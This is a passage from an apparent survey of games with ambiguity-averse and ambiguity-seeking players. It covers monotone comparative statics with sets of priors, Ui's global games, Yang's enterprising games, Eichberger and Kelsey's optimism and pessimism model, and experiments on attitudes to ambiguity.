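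One of their examples shows that a better set of beliefs in the sense of F1 can lead to a lower action. In the three states, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 21 from the low action and 0, 8 and 24 from the high action. The gain from the high action is $-5$, 3 and 3, which does not fall as the state rises.

| Distribution | Chances of the three states | Expected payoff, low action | Expected payoff, high action |
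|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 9 | 8 |
| $\mu$ | 1/4, 5/8, 1/8 | 7 | 8 |
| $\lambda'$ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 13 | 12 |

Let the lower set contain $\lambda$, $\mu$ and all their mixtures, and let the higher set contain only $\lambda'$, which dominates $\lambda$. With the lower set, the worst-case expected payoff is 7 for the low action and 8 for the high one, so the decision-maker chooses the high action. With the higher set, the payoffs are 13 for the low action and 12 for the high one, so the decision-maker chooses the low action. F2 fails because $\lambda'$ does not dominate $\mu$.

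To see why F2 is sufficient, take $x'\ge x$. Let $\lambda'$ be the worst distribution for $x'$ in $\Lambda(t')$ and $\lambda$ the worst for $x$ in $\Lambda(t)$, and choose $\mu$ and $\mu'$ as in F2. Since $\mu$ and $\mu'$ may not be the worst distributions for the actions we use them to evaluate,

$$f(x',t')+f(x,t)-f(x',t)-f(x,t')\;\ge\;\int g(x',s)\,d(\lambda'-\mu)+\int g(x,s)\,d(\lambda-\mu').$$

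The parallelogram makes $\lambda-\mu'$ equal to $-(\lambda'-\mu)$, so the right side is

$$\int\big[g(x',s)-g(x,s)\big]\,d(\lambda'-\mu).$$

This is non-negative because the gain from the higher action rises with $s$ and $\lambda'$ dominates $\mu$. F2 cannot be weakened even if we ask only for single crossing instead of increasing differences.

F2 holds if $\Lambda(t)$ contains all distributions between a lower and an upper one, and both bounds rise with $t$. It also holds if $\Lambda(t)$ contains all distributions with mean $t$. Such a set usually has no lowest member, so F2 covers cases where no single prior is the worst. Dziewulski and Quah apply the condition, for example, to an investor who divides wealth between a safe and a risky asset. If the investor's relative risk aversion is below 1, they put more in the risky asset as the set of beliefs about its return rises. Dziewulski and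 Quah also extend the condition to variational preferences, under which a person considers every distribution but attaches a penalty to the less plausible ones.

In a game, F2 repairs only part of the earlier proof. It ensures that a player's best reply rises with the player's type if that type affects only beliefs and the player has one rival, whose type is a number and whose strategy is monotone. But F2 does not cover changes in a rival's strategy, because those change the payoffs, while the parameter in F2 changes only the set of beliefs. In the two-state table, the set of priors is the same against both rivals, so F2 holds trivially, yet the best reply still falls.

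### Ambiguous signals in global games

In games with two actions, a simple condition on payoffs preserves complementarity. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, assumes that the payoff from the high action weakly rises with the state and with the share of players who choose it, while the payoff from the low action weakly falls with both. The high action's worst-case expected payoff then rises with the others' strategies and the low action's falls, so the gap between them rises even if the two worst-case priors differ. With a single prior, only the difference between the two payoffs would need to rise. The two-state table meets that weaker requirement but not Ui's, because in state 2 the low action's payoff is higher against a high rival than against a low one.

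Under the usual assumptions of global games, this gives a greatest and a least equilibrium, both in threshold strategies. Iterated elimination of dominated strategies leads to the same bounds, where "dominated" means worse under the maxmin rule.

Ui uses this framework to compare signals of ambiguous quality with signals that everybody knows to be poor. In his opening example, many players decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and $-1$ if it fails, and staying out pays 0. The project succeeds if the state is good and more than two thirds of the players invest. The state is good with probability one half. If players have no further information, everybody investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.

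Now let each player receive a private signal that is correct with probability $p$. If all players know that $p$ is 0.8, there are still two equilibria, one in which players invest after a good signal and one in which nobody invests. But if players know only that $p$ lies between one half and 1, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests. A player with a bad signal fears that $p$ is 1, so the state is certainly bad. A player with a good signal fears that $p$ is one half, which would make signals worthless. Half of the others would then have bad signals and stay out, which is enough to make the project fail.

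His main example uses normal distributions. Investing pays $\theta+l-1$, where $l$ is the share of players who invest, and staying out pays 0. The state $\theta$ has mean $y$ and precision $\eta$, and private signals have precision $\xi$. If $\xi$ is known, a player whose signal equals the equilibrium threshold $\kappa$ must be indifferent, so

$$m_\xi=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\xi(\eta+\xi)}{\eta+2\xi}}\;(\kappa-m_\xi)\right),\qquad m_\xi=\frac{\eta y+\xi\kappa}{\eta+\xi}.$$

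Here $m_\xi$ is the player's estimate of the state, and the right side is the share of others the player expects to stay out. If players know only that the precision $\xi$ lies in some range, the smallest value of the left side minus the right side over that range must be zero at a threshold. The greatest threshold is then the highest one found in any game where the precision is known and lies in that range. Above this threshold, investing is profitable at every precision in the range, and at the threshold a player breaks even at one of them.

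The next table gives the equilibrium thresholds for $\eta=2$. Each case has one equilibrium, in which players invest if their signal is above the threshold.

| Precision of signals | Threshold if $y=0.55$ | Threshold if $y=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | −0.86 | 1.86 |
| Unknown, from 0.6 to 10 | 0.48 | 1.86 |

Imprecise signals push players towards the action that is better on average when half of the others invest. That action is investing if $y$ is above one half and staying out if $y$ is below. Ambiguous signals always push players towards staying out, the safe action. When $y=0.55$, lowering the precision from 1 to 0.6 makes more players invest, but making it ambiguous makes fewer invest.

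If $y$ is below one half, poor and ambiguous signals both discourage investment, but they differ in how many equilibria they allow. With $y=0.4$ and a known precision of 0.1, there are three equilibria, with thresholds of about $-7.8$, $-1.1$ and 13. In the first, about 99% of players invest, in the second about 68%, and in the third almost none. If players know only that the precision lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, there is only one equilibrium, with a threshold of about 12,000, so in effect nobody invests.

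An earlier version of the paper, Ui (2021), explains this through the limiting case in which signals may be uninformative. Investing after every signal is not an equilibrium, because a player with a very bad signal fears that it is reliable. An intermediate threshold is not an equilibrium either. Whatever the signal, a player fears that it is uninformative, so that half of the others will stay out and the expected payoff from investing is $y-\tfrac12<0$. Never investing is therefore the only equilibrium.

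In models of financial crises, the effect of ambiguity depends on which action is safe. A trader who does not attack a currency gets a sure payoff, so news of more ambiguous quality discourages attacks and makes a currency crisis less likely. A creditor who refuses to renew a loan also gets a sure payoff, so such news encourages refusals and makes a debt crisis more likely, since a debt crisis occurs when too many creditors refuse. Felipe Iachan and Plamen Nenov found in 2015 that news of poor but known quality makes a currency crisis more likely but does not affect the likelihood of a debt crisis in Morris and Shin's model. According to Ui, a laboratory experiment he ran with Toshiji Kawagoe, using a two-player global game, supports the prediction that poor and ambiguous signals can move behaviour in opposite directions.

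## Optimistic players, and doubt about what others will do

A cautious player's actions can stop being complements because a change in a rival's action may change which prior is the worst. Yang studies the opposite attitude in what he calls an enterprising game, where a player judges an action by its highest expected payoff over a set $C$ of priors:

$$\max_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[u(a)].$$

He suggests that such optimism is part of what leads people to bid in auctions, go exploring and start firms. In Ellsberg's urn, an optimist makes the opposite choices to a cautious player. The optimist bets on black instead of red because black could win with probability 2/3, and on "red or yellow" instead of "black or yellow" because "red or yellow" could be certain to win.

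An optimist never gains by randomising. In the urn, tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow wins only a third of the time, while a bet on black alone could win two thirds of the time. An optimist must judge all the actions in a lottery by the same prior, but can judge each action alone by the prior that suits it best. Any equilibrium in pure strategies therefore remains an equilibrium if players may randomise. Proving that an equilibrium exists is harder, because Kakutani's theorem requires best replies to form a convex set, and an optimist's best lotteries may not. Tarski's theorem does not require convexity, so it can still work if best replies rise with other players' strategies.

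### Why optimism can preserve complementarity

Yang's main tool is a lemma about maximisation. Let $X$ and $Y$ be partially ordered sets and $Z$ a lattice. For each $y$, someone chooses $z$ from a set $Z(y)$ to obtain

$$g(x,y)=\max_{z\in Z(y)}f(x,y,z).$$

Suppose $f$ has increasing differences in each pair of variables and is supermodular in $z$. Suppose also that each $Z(y)$ is a sublattice, meaning it contains the join and meet of any two of its members, and that $Z(y)$ rises with $y$ in the strong set order. Then $g$ has increasing differences in $x$ and $y$.

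To prove it, take $x'\ge x$ and $y'\ge y$. Let $z_1$ be a best choice at $(x,y')$ and $z_2$ a best choice at $(x',y)$. Because the sets rise, $z_1\vee z_2$ is available at $y'$ and $z_1\wedge z_2$ is available at $y$. It follows that

$$\begin{aligned}
g(x',y')-g(x,y')&\ge f(x',y',z_1\vee z_2)-f(x,y',z_1)\\
&\ge f(x',y,z_1\vee z_2)-f(x,y,z_1)\\
&\ge f(x',y,z_2)-f(x,y,z_1\wedge z_2)\\
&\ge g(x',y)-g(x,y).
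\end{aligned}$$

The top and bottom lines hold because a maximum is at least the value of any available choice. The second line lowers $y'$ to $y$, which cannot increase the gain from raising $x$ and $z$. The third line uses increasing differences in $x$ and $z$ together with supermodularity in $z$. If no best choice exists, the same argument works with choices that are almost best.

In a game, $x$ is the player's own action, $y$ is the rivals' strategies or the player's own type, and $z$ is the prior that the optimist selects. Suppose the priors are distributions over a one-dimensional state $\omega$. Under first-order stochastic dominance, the cumulative distribution function of the join of two priors is the pointwise minimum of their cumulative distribution functions, and that of the meet is the pointwise maximum. The minimum and maximum have the same sum as the original two functions,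 so expected payoffs satisfy the supermodularity inequality in the prior with equality.

In the two-state table of the previous section, the rival's higher action, like the player's own, moves payoff from state 1 to state 2. Against a low rival, the optimist's best case is 5 from the low action and 4 from the high one. Against a high rival, it is 5 from the low action and 9 from the high one. The optimist therefore matches the rival's action, while the cautious player did the opposite. When the rival moves up, state 2 becomes the better state, and the optimist chooses as if it will occur. The high action gives the higher payoff in that state. If the rival wants to match the player, the game has two pure equilibria, one in which both play low and one in which both play high, whereas it had none when the player was cautious.

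The lemma's proof also works with a minimum instead of a maximum if $f$ has decreasing differences in $y$ and $z$, so caution preserves complementarity in that case. If we swap the names of the rival's two actions in the table, the rival's "higher" action moves payoff from state 2 to state 1, and the player's gain from the high action still does not depend on the rival's action. The cautious player's best reply now rises with the rival's action and the optimist's falls, so neither attitude preserves complementarity in every game.

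### Yang's two theorems

Yang applies the lemma to Bayesian games in which each player has finitely many types and chooses a number, from a finite set or a closed interval. Payoffs are continuous and depend on an outside state as well as on everyone's types and actions. A player has a single belief about the rivals' types, as in the standard theory, but a set of priors about the state. Yang assumes that

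- a player's payoff rises with the state;
- it has increasing differences between the player's own action and everything else (all types, the rivals' actions and the state), and between the state and all types and rivals' actions;
- beliefs about rivals' types rise with the player's own type;
- each set of priors about the state is a sublattice, and these sets rise with the player's own type.

Yang also needs one of two restrictions. Either a player's own type carries no information about the rivals' types, or the rivals' types carry no information about the state. Without either restriction, two priors could differ only in what they predict about the state when a rival's type is low. A player with a higher type considers a low rival type less likely, so that player may gain less from switching to the more favourable prior. The lemma would then fail, because it requires increasing differences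 between type and prior. When the rivals' types carry information about the state, Yang lets players consider only priors under which higher rival types go with higher states.

Under these conditions, Yang proves that the monotone equilibria in pure strategies form a nonempty complete lattice, so there is a greatest and a least one. His other theorem adds a parameter $\lambda$, which may affect payoffs, beliefs and sets of priors. The greatest and least monotone equilibria both rise with $\lambda$ if

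- payoffs have increasing differences between $\lambda$ and both the player's own action and the state;
- the sets of priors rise with $\lambda$;
- beliefs about rivals' types rise with $\lambda$ too, or stay fixed in the case where a player's type says nothing about them.

This extends the baseline result on changes in payoffs and beliefs to players who have several priors and are optimistic.

Yang allows the state to have several components and assumes that distributions over such states form a lattice. The earlier example of two distributions without a least upper bound showed that they do not, so the proof is reliable only when the state is one-dimensional. In that case, a closed sublattice of priors has a highest member, which is the best prior for every action because payoffs rise with the state. The theorem of Van Zandt and Vives then already gives the same conclusions, as it did for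 cautious players when one prior was always the worst.

The lemma is essential when payoffs do not always rise with the state, as in the two-state table. There, an optimist facing a low rival puts more weight on state 1 when playing low and more on state 2 when playing high. When the state is one-dimensional, Yang's proof does not require payoffs to rise with it, so the theorems also cover such games.

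Price competition with uncertain demand is Yang's own application. In a simplified version, two firms with unit costs of 2 each sell

$$12+t_i+\omega-2p_i+p_j$$

units. The local demand factor $t_i$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently across firms, and only firm $i$ knows it. The market-wide factor $\omega$ is 0 or 2, and both firms think that the probability of 2 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Optimistic firms act as if it were 0.6 and charge about 5.78 when local demand is low and 6.03 when it is high. Cautious firms act as if it were 0.2 and charge 5.51 and 5.76. Raising the upper end of the range to 0.8 raises the optimists' prices by 0.13 and leaves the cautious firms' prices unchanged.

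Van Zandt and Vives allow more than Yang in most other respects. Types may form a continuum, and both types and actions may have several dimensions. A player's belief may both depend on the player's own type and link the rivals' types to the state. Their greatest and least equilibria bound all the others, while Yang compares only monotone equilibria. The earlier bounding argument carries over to Yang's pure equilibria, however, because an optimist's best reply rises with the rivals' strategies even when those strategies are not monotone. Yang also allows sets of priors about the state, and the relevant prior can vary with the action.

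The lemma is harder to apply to ambiguity about the rivals' types. In the adoption game, if the rival switches from adopting only as H to always adopting, an adopter benefits only when the rival is L. The payoff therefore has decreasing differences in the rival's strategy and type, but the lemma requires increasing differences.

### Attitudes in between

Many people may be neither wholly cautious nor wholly optimistic. A common rule, which Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, use for games, values an action at

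$$w\min_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[u(a)]+(1-w)\max_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[u(a)],$$

where $w$ is the weight on the worst prior. Caution corresponds to $w=1$ and optimism to $w=0$.

Consider the adoption game with $k=0$, where type H believes that the probability of a high rival lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the rival adopts only as H, type H gains $-0.1$ from adopting under the worst prior and 0.1 under the best. Its valuation is

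$$-0.1w+0.1(1-w)=0.1-0.2w,$$

so "only H adopts" remains an equilibrium if $w$ is at most 0.5. Widening the range to between 0.5 and 0.9 raises this limit to 0.75, although it made no difference to a fully cautious player. In the version of the game where staying out is the risky choice, the condition is reversed, and H adopts only if $w$ is at least 0.5.

This ambiguity is about the rival's type, so Yang's theorem does not cover the example. In the original version, best replies still rise with the rival's strategy for every $w$, because both the worst and the best expected payoffs from adopting rise with that strategy.

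With other payoffs, complementarity can depend on $w$. In the two-state table, the high action yields $2w-1$ more than the low action if the rival plays low, and $4-8w$ more if the rival plays high. This gain rises with the rival's action only if $w\le0.5$.

### When players doubt one another's behaviour

In all these games, players are unsure about types or an outside state but know which strategies the others use. In *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, Eichberger and Kelsey (2013) consider games without private information in which players are unsure what the others will do.

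A capacity can describe a player's beliefs by assigning each set of rival strategies a number between 0 and 1. Adding strategies to a set never lowers its number, but the numbers need not add up as probabilities do. For example, a firm might assign 0.3 to its rival adopting and 0.5 to its rival staying out. The missing 0.2 measures the ambiguity. To evaluate an action, the firm lists its possible payoffs from best to worst and weights each one by how much it adds to the capacity of the payoffs listed so far. The weighted sum is called the Choquet integral. An action that pays 1 if the rival adopts, and 0 otherwise, is then worth 0.3, and one that pays 1 only if the rival stays out is worth 0.5. A maxmin player who thought the probability of adoption was between 0.3 and 0.5 would assign the same values. An optimist with the same range would value the two actions at 0.5 and 0.7.

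In their simplest case, player $i$ expects the others to play $s_{-i}^*$ but gives weight $\delta$ to doubts about this. Eichberger and Kelsey assume that payoffs have increasing differences and that each player benefits when others act higher. The worst case is then that all the others take their lowest actions, $\underline s_{-i}$, and the best is that they take their highest, $\bar s_{-i}$. Player $i$ chooses $s_i$ to maximise

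$$(1-\delta)\,u_i(s_i,s_{-i}^*)+\delta\big[w\,u_i(s_i,\underline s_{-i})+(1-w)\,u_i(s_i,\bar s_{-i})\big].$$

The worst and best cases are the same for every $s_i$, so the player's objective is a weighted sum of three payoffs with fixed weights, and it still has increasing differences. A player's best reply therefore rises when they expect the others to choose higher strategies. An equilibrium is a profile $s^*$ in which each player's strategy is a best reply under this objective.

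Eichberger and Kelsey prove that, with finite strategy sets, an equilibrium exists for any degree of ambiguity and any mixture of optimism and pessimism. They use lattice methods because optimism makes preferences non-convex.

They also prove that the greatest and least equilibria fall when a player becomes more pessimistic. A larger $w$ moves weight from high rival actions to low ones, and a player gains less from a high action when rivals' actions are low. For beliefs more general than the formula above, this result requires that players care only about some aggregate of the others' actions, such as total effort. A player then ranks the others' strategies in the same order whatever action she takes herself.

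The search game with $\theta=1$ and $g(a)=3a^2-2a^3$, now between two traders, illustrates both effects. Effort is continuous here, but the reasoning is the same. In equilibrium both choose an effort that satisfies

$$a=\delta(1-w)+(1-\delta)\,g(a).$$

| Weight on doubt $\delta$ | Pessimists ($w=1$) | Mixed ($w=0.5$) | Optimists ($w=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0, 0.50, 1 |
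| 0.1 | 0, 0.67, 0.83 | 0.06, 0.50, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.33, 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Across each row, optimism raises the greatest and least equilibria and lowers the middle one. Down each column, more ambiguity eventually leaves only one equilibrium. As $\delta$ rises, players respond less to what they expect others to do, so the best-reply curve flattens until it can cross the diagonal only once. For pessimists, a little doubt is enough to leave one equilibrium, since the high-effort one disappears once $\delta$ exceeds 1/9. At $\delta=0.1$, pessimists have the same equilibria as traders without doubts whose match value is 0.9.

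Eichberger and Kelsey find that with enough ambiguity there is a single equilibrium in pure strategies if players are sufficiently pessimistic or sufficiently optimistic. This equilibrium lies at or below the least equilibrium of the game without ambiguity if players are pessimistic, and at or above the greatest if they are optimistic. The result requires each player to have only one best reply when all the others take their lowest actions, and only one when they all take their highest. Global games also select one equilibrium, but they do so through private information, whereas this model has no types.

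Optimism can also sustain cooperation in games without complementarity. Eichberger and Kelsey's example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to exit or continue:

- if player 1 exits at once, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0;
- if player 2 exits next, they get 0 and 6;
- if player 1 then exits, they get 11 and 5;
- if player 1 continues again, both get 10.

In the only Nash equilibrium outcome, player 1 exits at once. Suppose instead that player 2 expects player 1 to continue once and then exit, but has doubts of $\delta=0.4$ and splits that weight equally between the best and worst cases. Exiting is worth $0.6\times6+0.2\times6=4.8$ to player 2, and continuing is worth $0.6\times5+0.2\times10=5$. So player 2 continues, hoping that player 1 will continue a second time. If player 1 expects this, player 1 continues once and then exits, and the players get 11 and 5 instead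 of 1 and 0.

Hartmann and Kelsey prove that equilibria exist without complementarity and for every $w$. They fix the size and shape of a player's set of priors about a rival's behaviour but let its position vary. For example, if an urn with 100 balls contains at least 20 white and 40 black ones, the probability of white lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If it contains at least 10 white and 50 black ones, the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5. They regard these situations as equally ambiguous because 40 balls are of unknown colour in both. If some strategy has positive probability under every prior in the set, the possible positions of the set correspond one to one to ordinary mixed strategies. They can then use a standard fixed-point theorem, though it does not give a greatest or least equilibrium.

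### Experiments on attitudes to ambiguity

The share of people who appear optimistic depends partly on how optimism is measured. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, ran experiments with 404 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 272 of them in the first. Each participant considered six envelopes, each containing 36 coloured slips. Participants knew the number of red slips, which ranged from 9 to 14 across the envelopes, but not how many of the rest were green or blue. They chose a colour to bet on for each envelope. A die roll then selected one envelope, and a correct bet on it paid \$10.

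Someone who is neutral towards ambiguity has no reason to favour green over blue or blue over green, so they should treat each as half of the slips that aren't red and switch to red at about 12 red slips. Participants who switched earlier gave up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity, while those who still avoided red at 13 gave up some chance of winning to choose an ambiguous colour.

| Attitude | Share of participants |
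|---|---|
| Neutral | 60.2% |
| Averse | 8.1% |
| Seeking | 11.8% |
| No consistent pattern | 19.5% |

Yang cites this research as evidence that ambiguity seeking can be as common as ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity seeking was slightly more common in this research, but both were rare. The published article, *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013), also reports that a large majority of subjects were neutral toward ambiguity.

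Earlier experiments often found much more ambiguity aversion. Charness and colleagues suspect this is partly because participants there had to bet on a particular ambiguous colour, and may have feared that the experimenter had rigged the draw against it. When the researchers removed the choice of colour from their own experiment, ambiguity-averse choices became significantly more common.

They also had participants discuss their bets in pairs and then choose again. In some sessions, partners who agreed received a bonus, small enough that nobody should have changed their bets for the money alone. Ambiguity seekers and inconsistent participants tended to move towards neutrality after talking to a neutral partner, especially when there was a bonus. There was no clear pattern when ambiguity-averse participants were paired with neutral ones.

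People's attitudes to ambiguity in urn experiments may not carry over to games. Eichberger and Kelsey cite a 2011 experiment by Asen Ivanov in which more people were ambiguity-loving than ambiguity-averse when playing games. But Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, found evidence of ambiguity aversion when they added an option that carried no ambiguity to a coordination game. Participants chose this option quite often, even though nobody chooses it in a Nash equilibrium and iterated elimination of dominated strategies removes it.

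For example, suppose a player gets 2 for matching the other's choice of left or right, 0 for failing to match, and 0.8 for a safe option. Whatever probability the player assigns to the other choosing left, the better of left and right has an expected payoff of at least 1, so no single belief justifies the safe option. But a player who expects the other to choose left but has doubts of weight $\delta$ values left at $2(1-\delta w)$, and prefers the safe option if $\delta w$ exceeds 0.6.

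In the experiment, the row players' choices were also consistent with randomising between their strategies, so ambiguity aversion need not explain the behaviour of both row and column players.

Kelsey and le Roux (2017), in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making*, compared how people play games with how they bet on draws from urns. Ambiguity affected behaviour more in the games, and participants tended to seek ambiguity when deciding alone but to avoid it when playing against others. Ambiguity also had opposite effects in games of strategic complements and strategic substitutes, as Eichberger and Kelsey had predicted in 2002. This is because someone who fears that a partner will contribute little to a joint project contributes less if contributions are complements, but more if they are substitutes.

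Two experiments tested whether people have more doubt about opponents from another country or culture. In *Strategic substitutes, complements and ambiguity* (le Roux and Kelsey, 2015), participants again often chose a safe strategy that was not part of a Nash equilibrium, but whether the opponent was local or foreign made little difference. In *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, Laban-Peryman and Kelsey had British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter play a stag hunt and a bargaining game against someone of their own or the other culture. The researchers had expected safer choices between cultures, but the students seemed to use cultural stereotypes to predict what their opponents would do.
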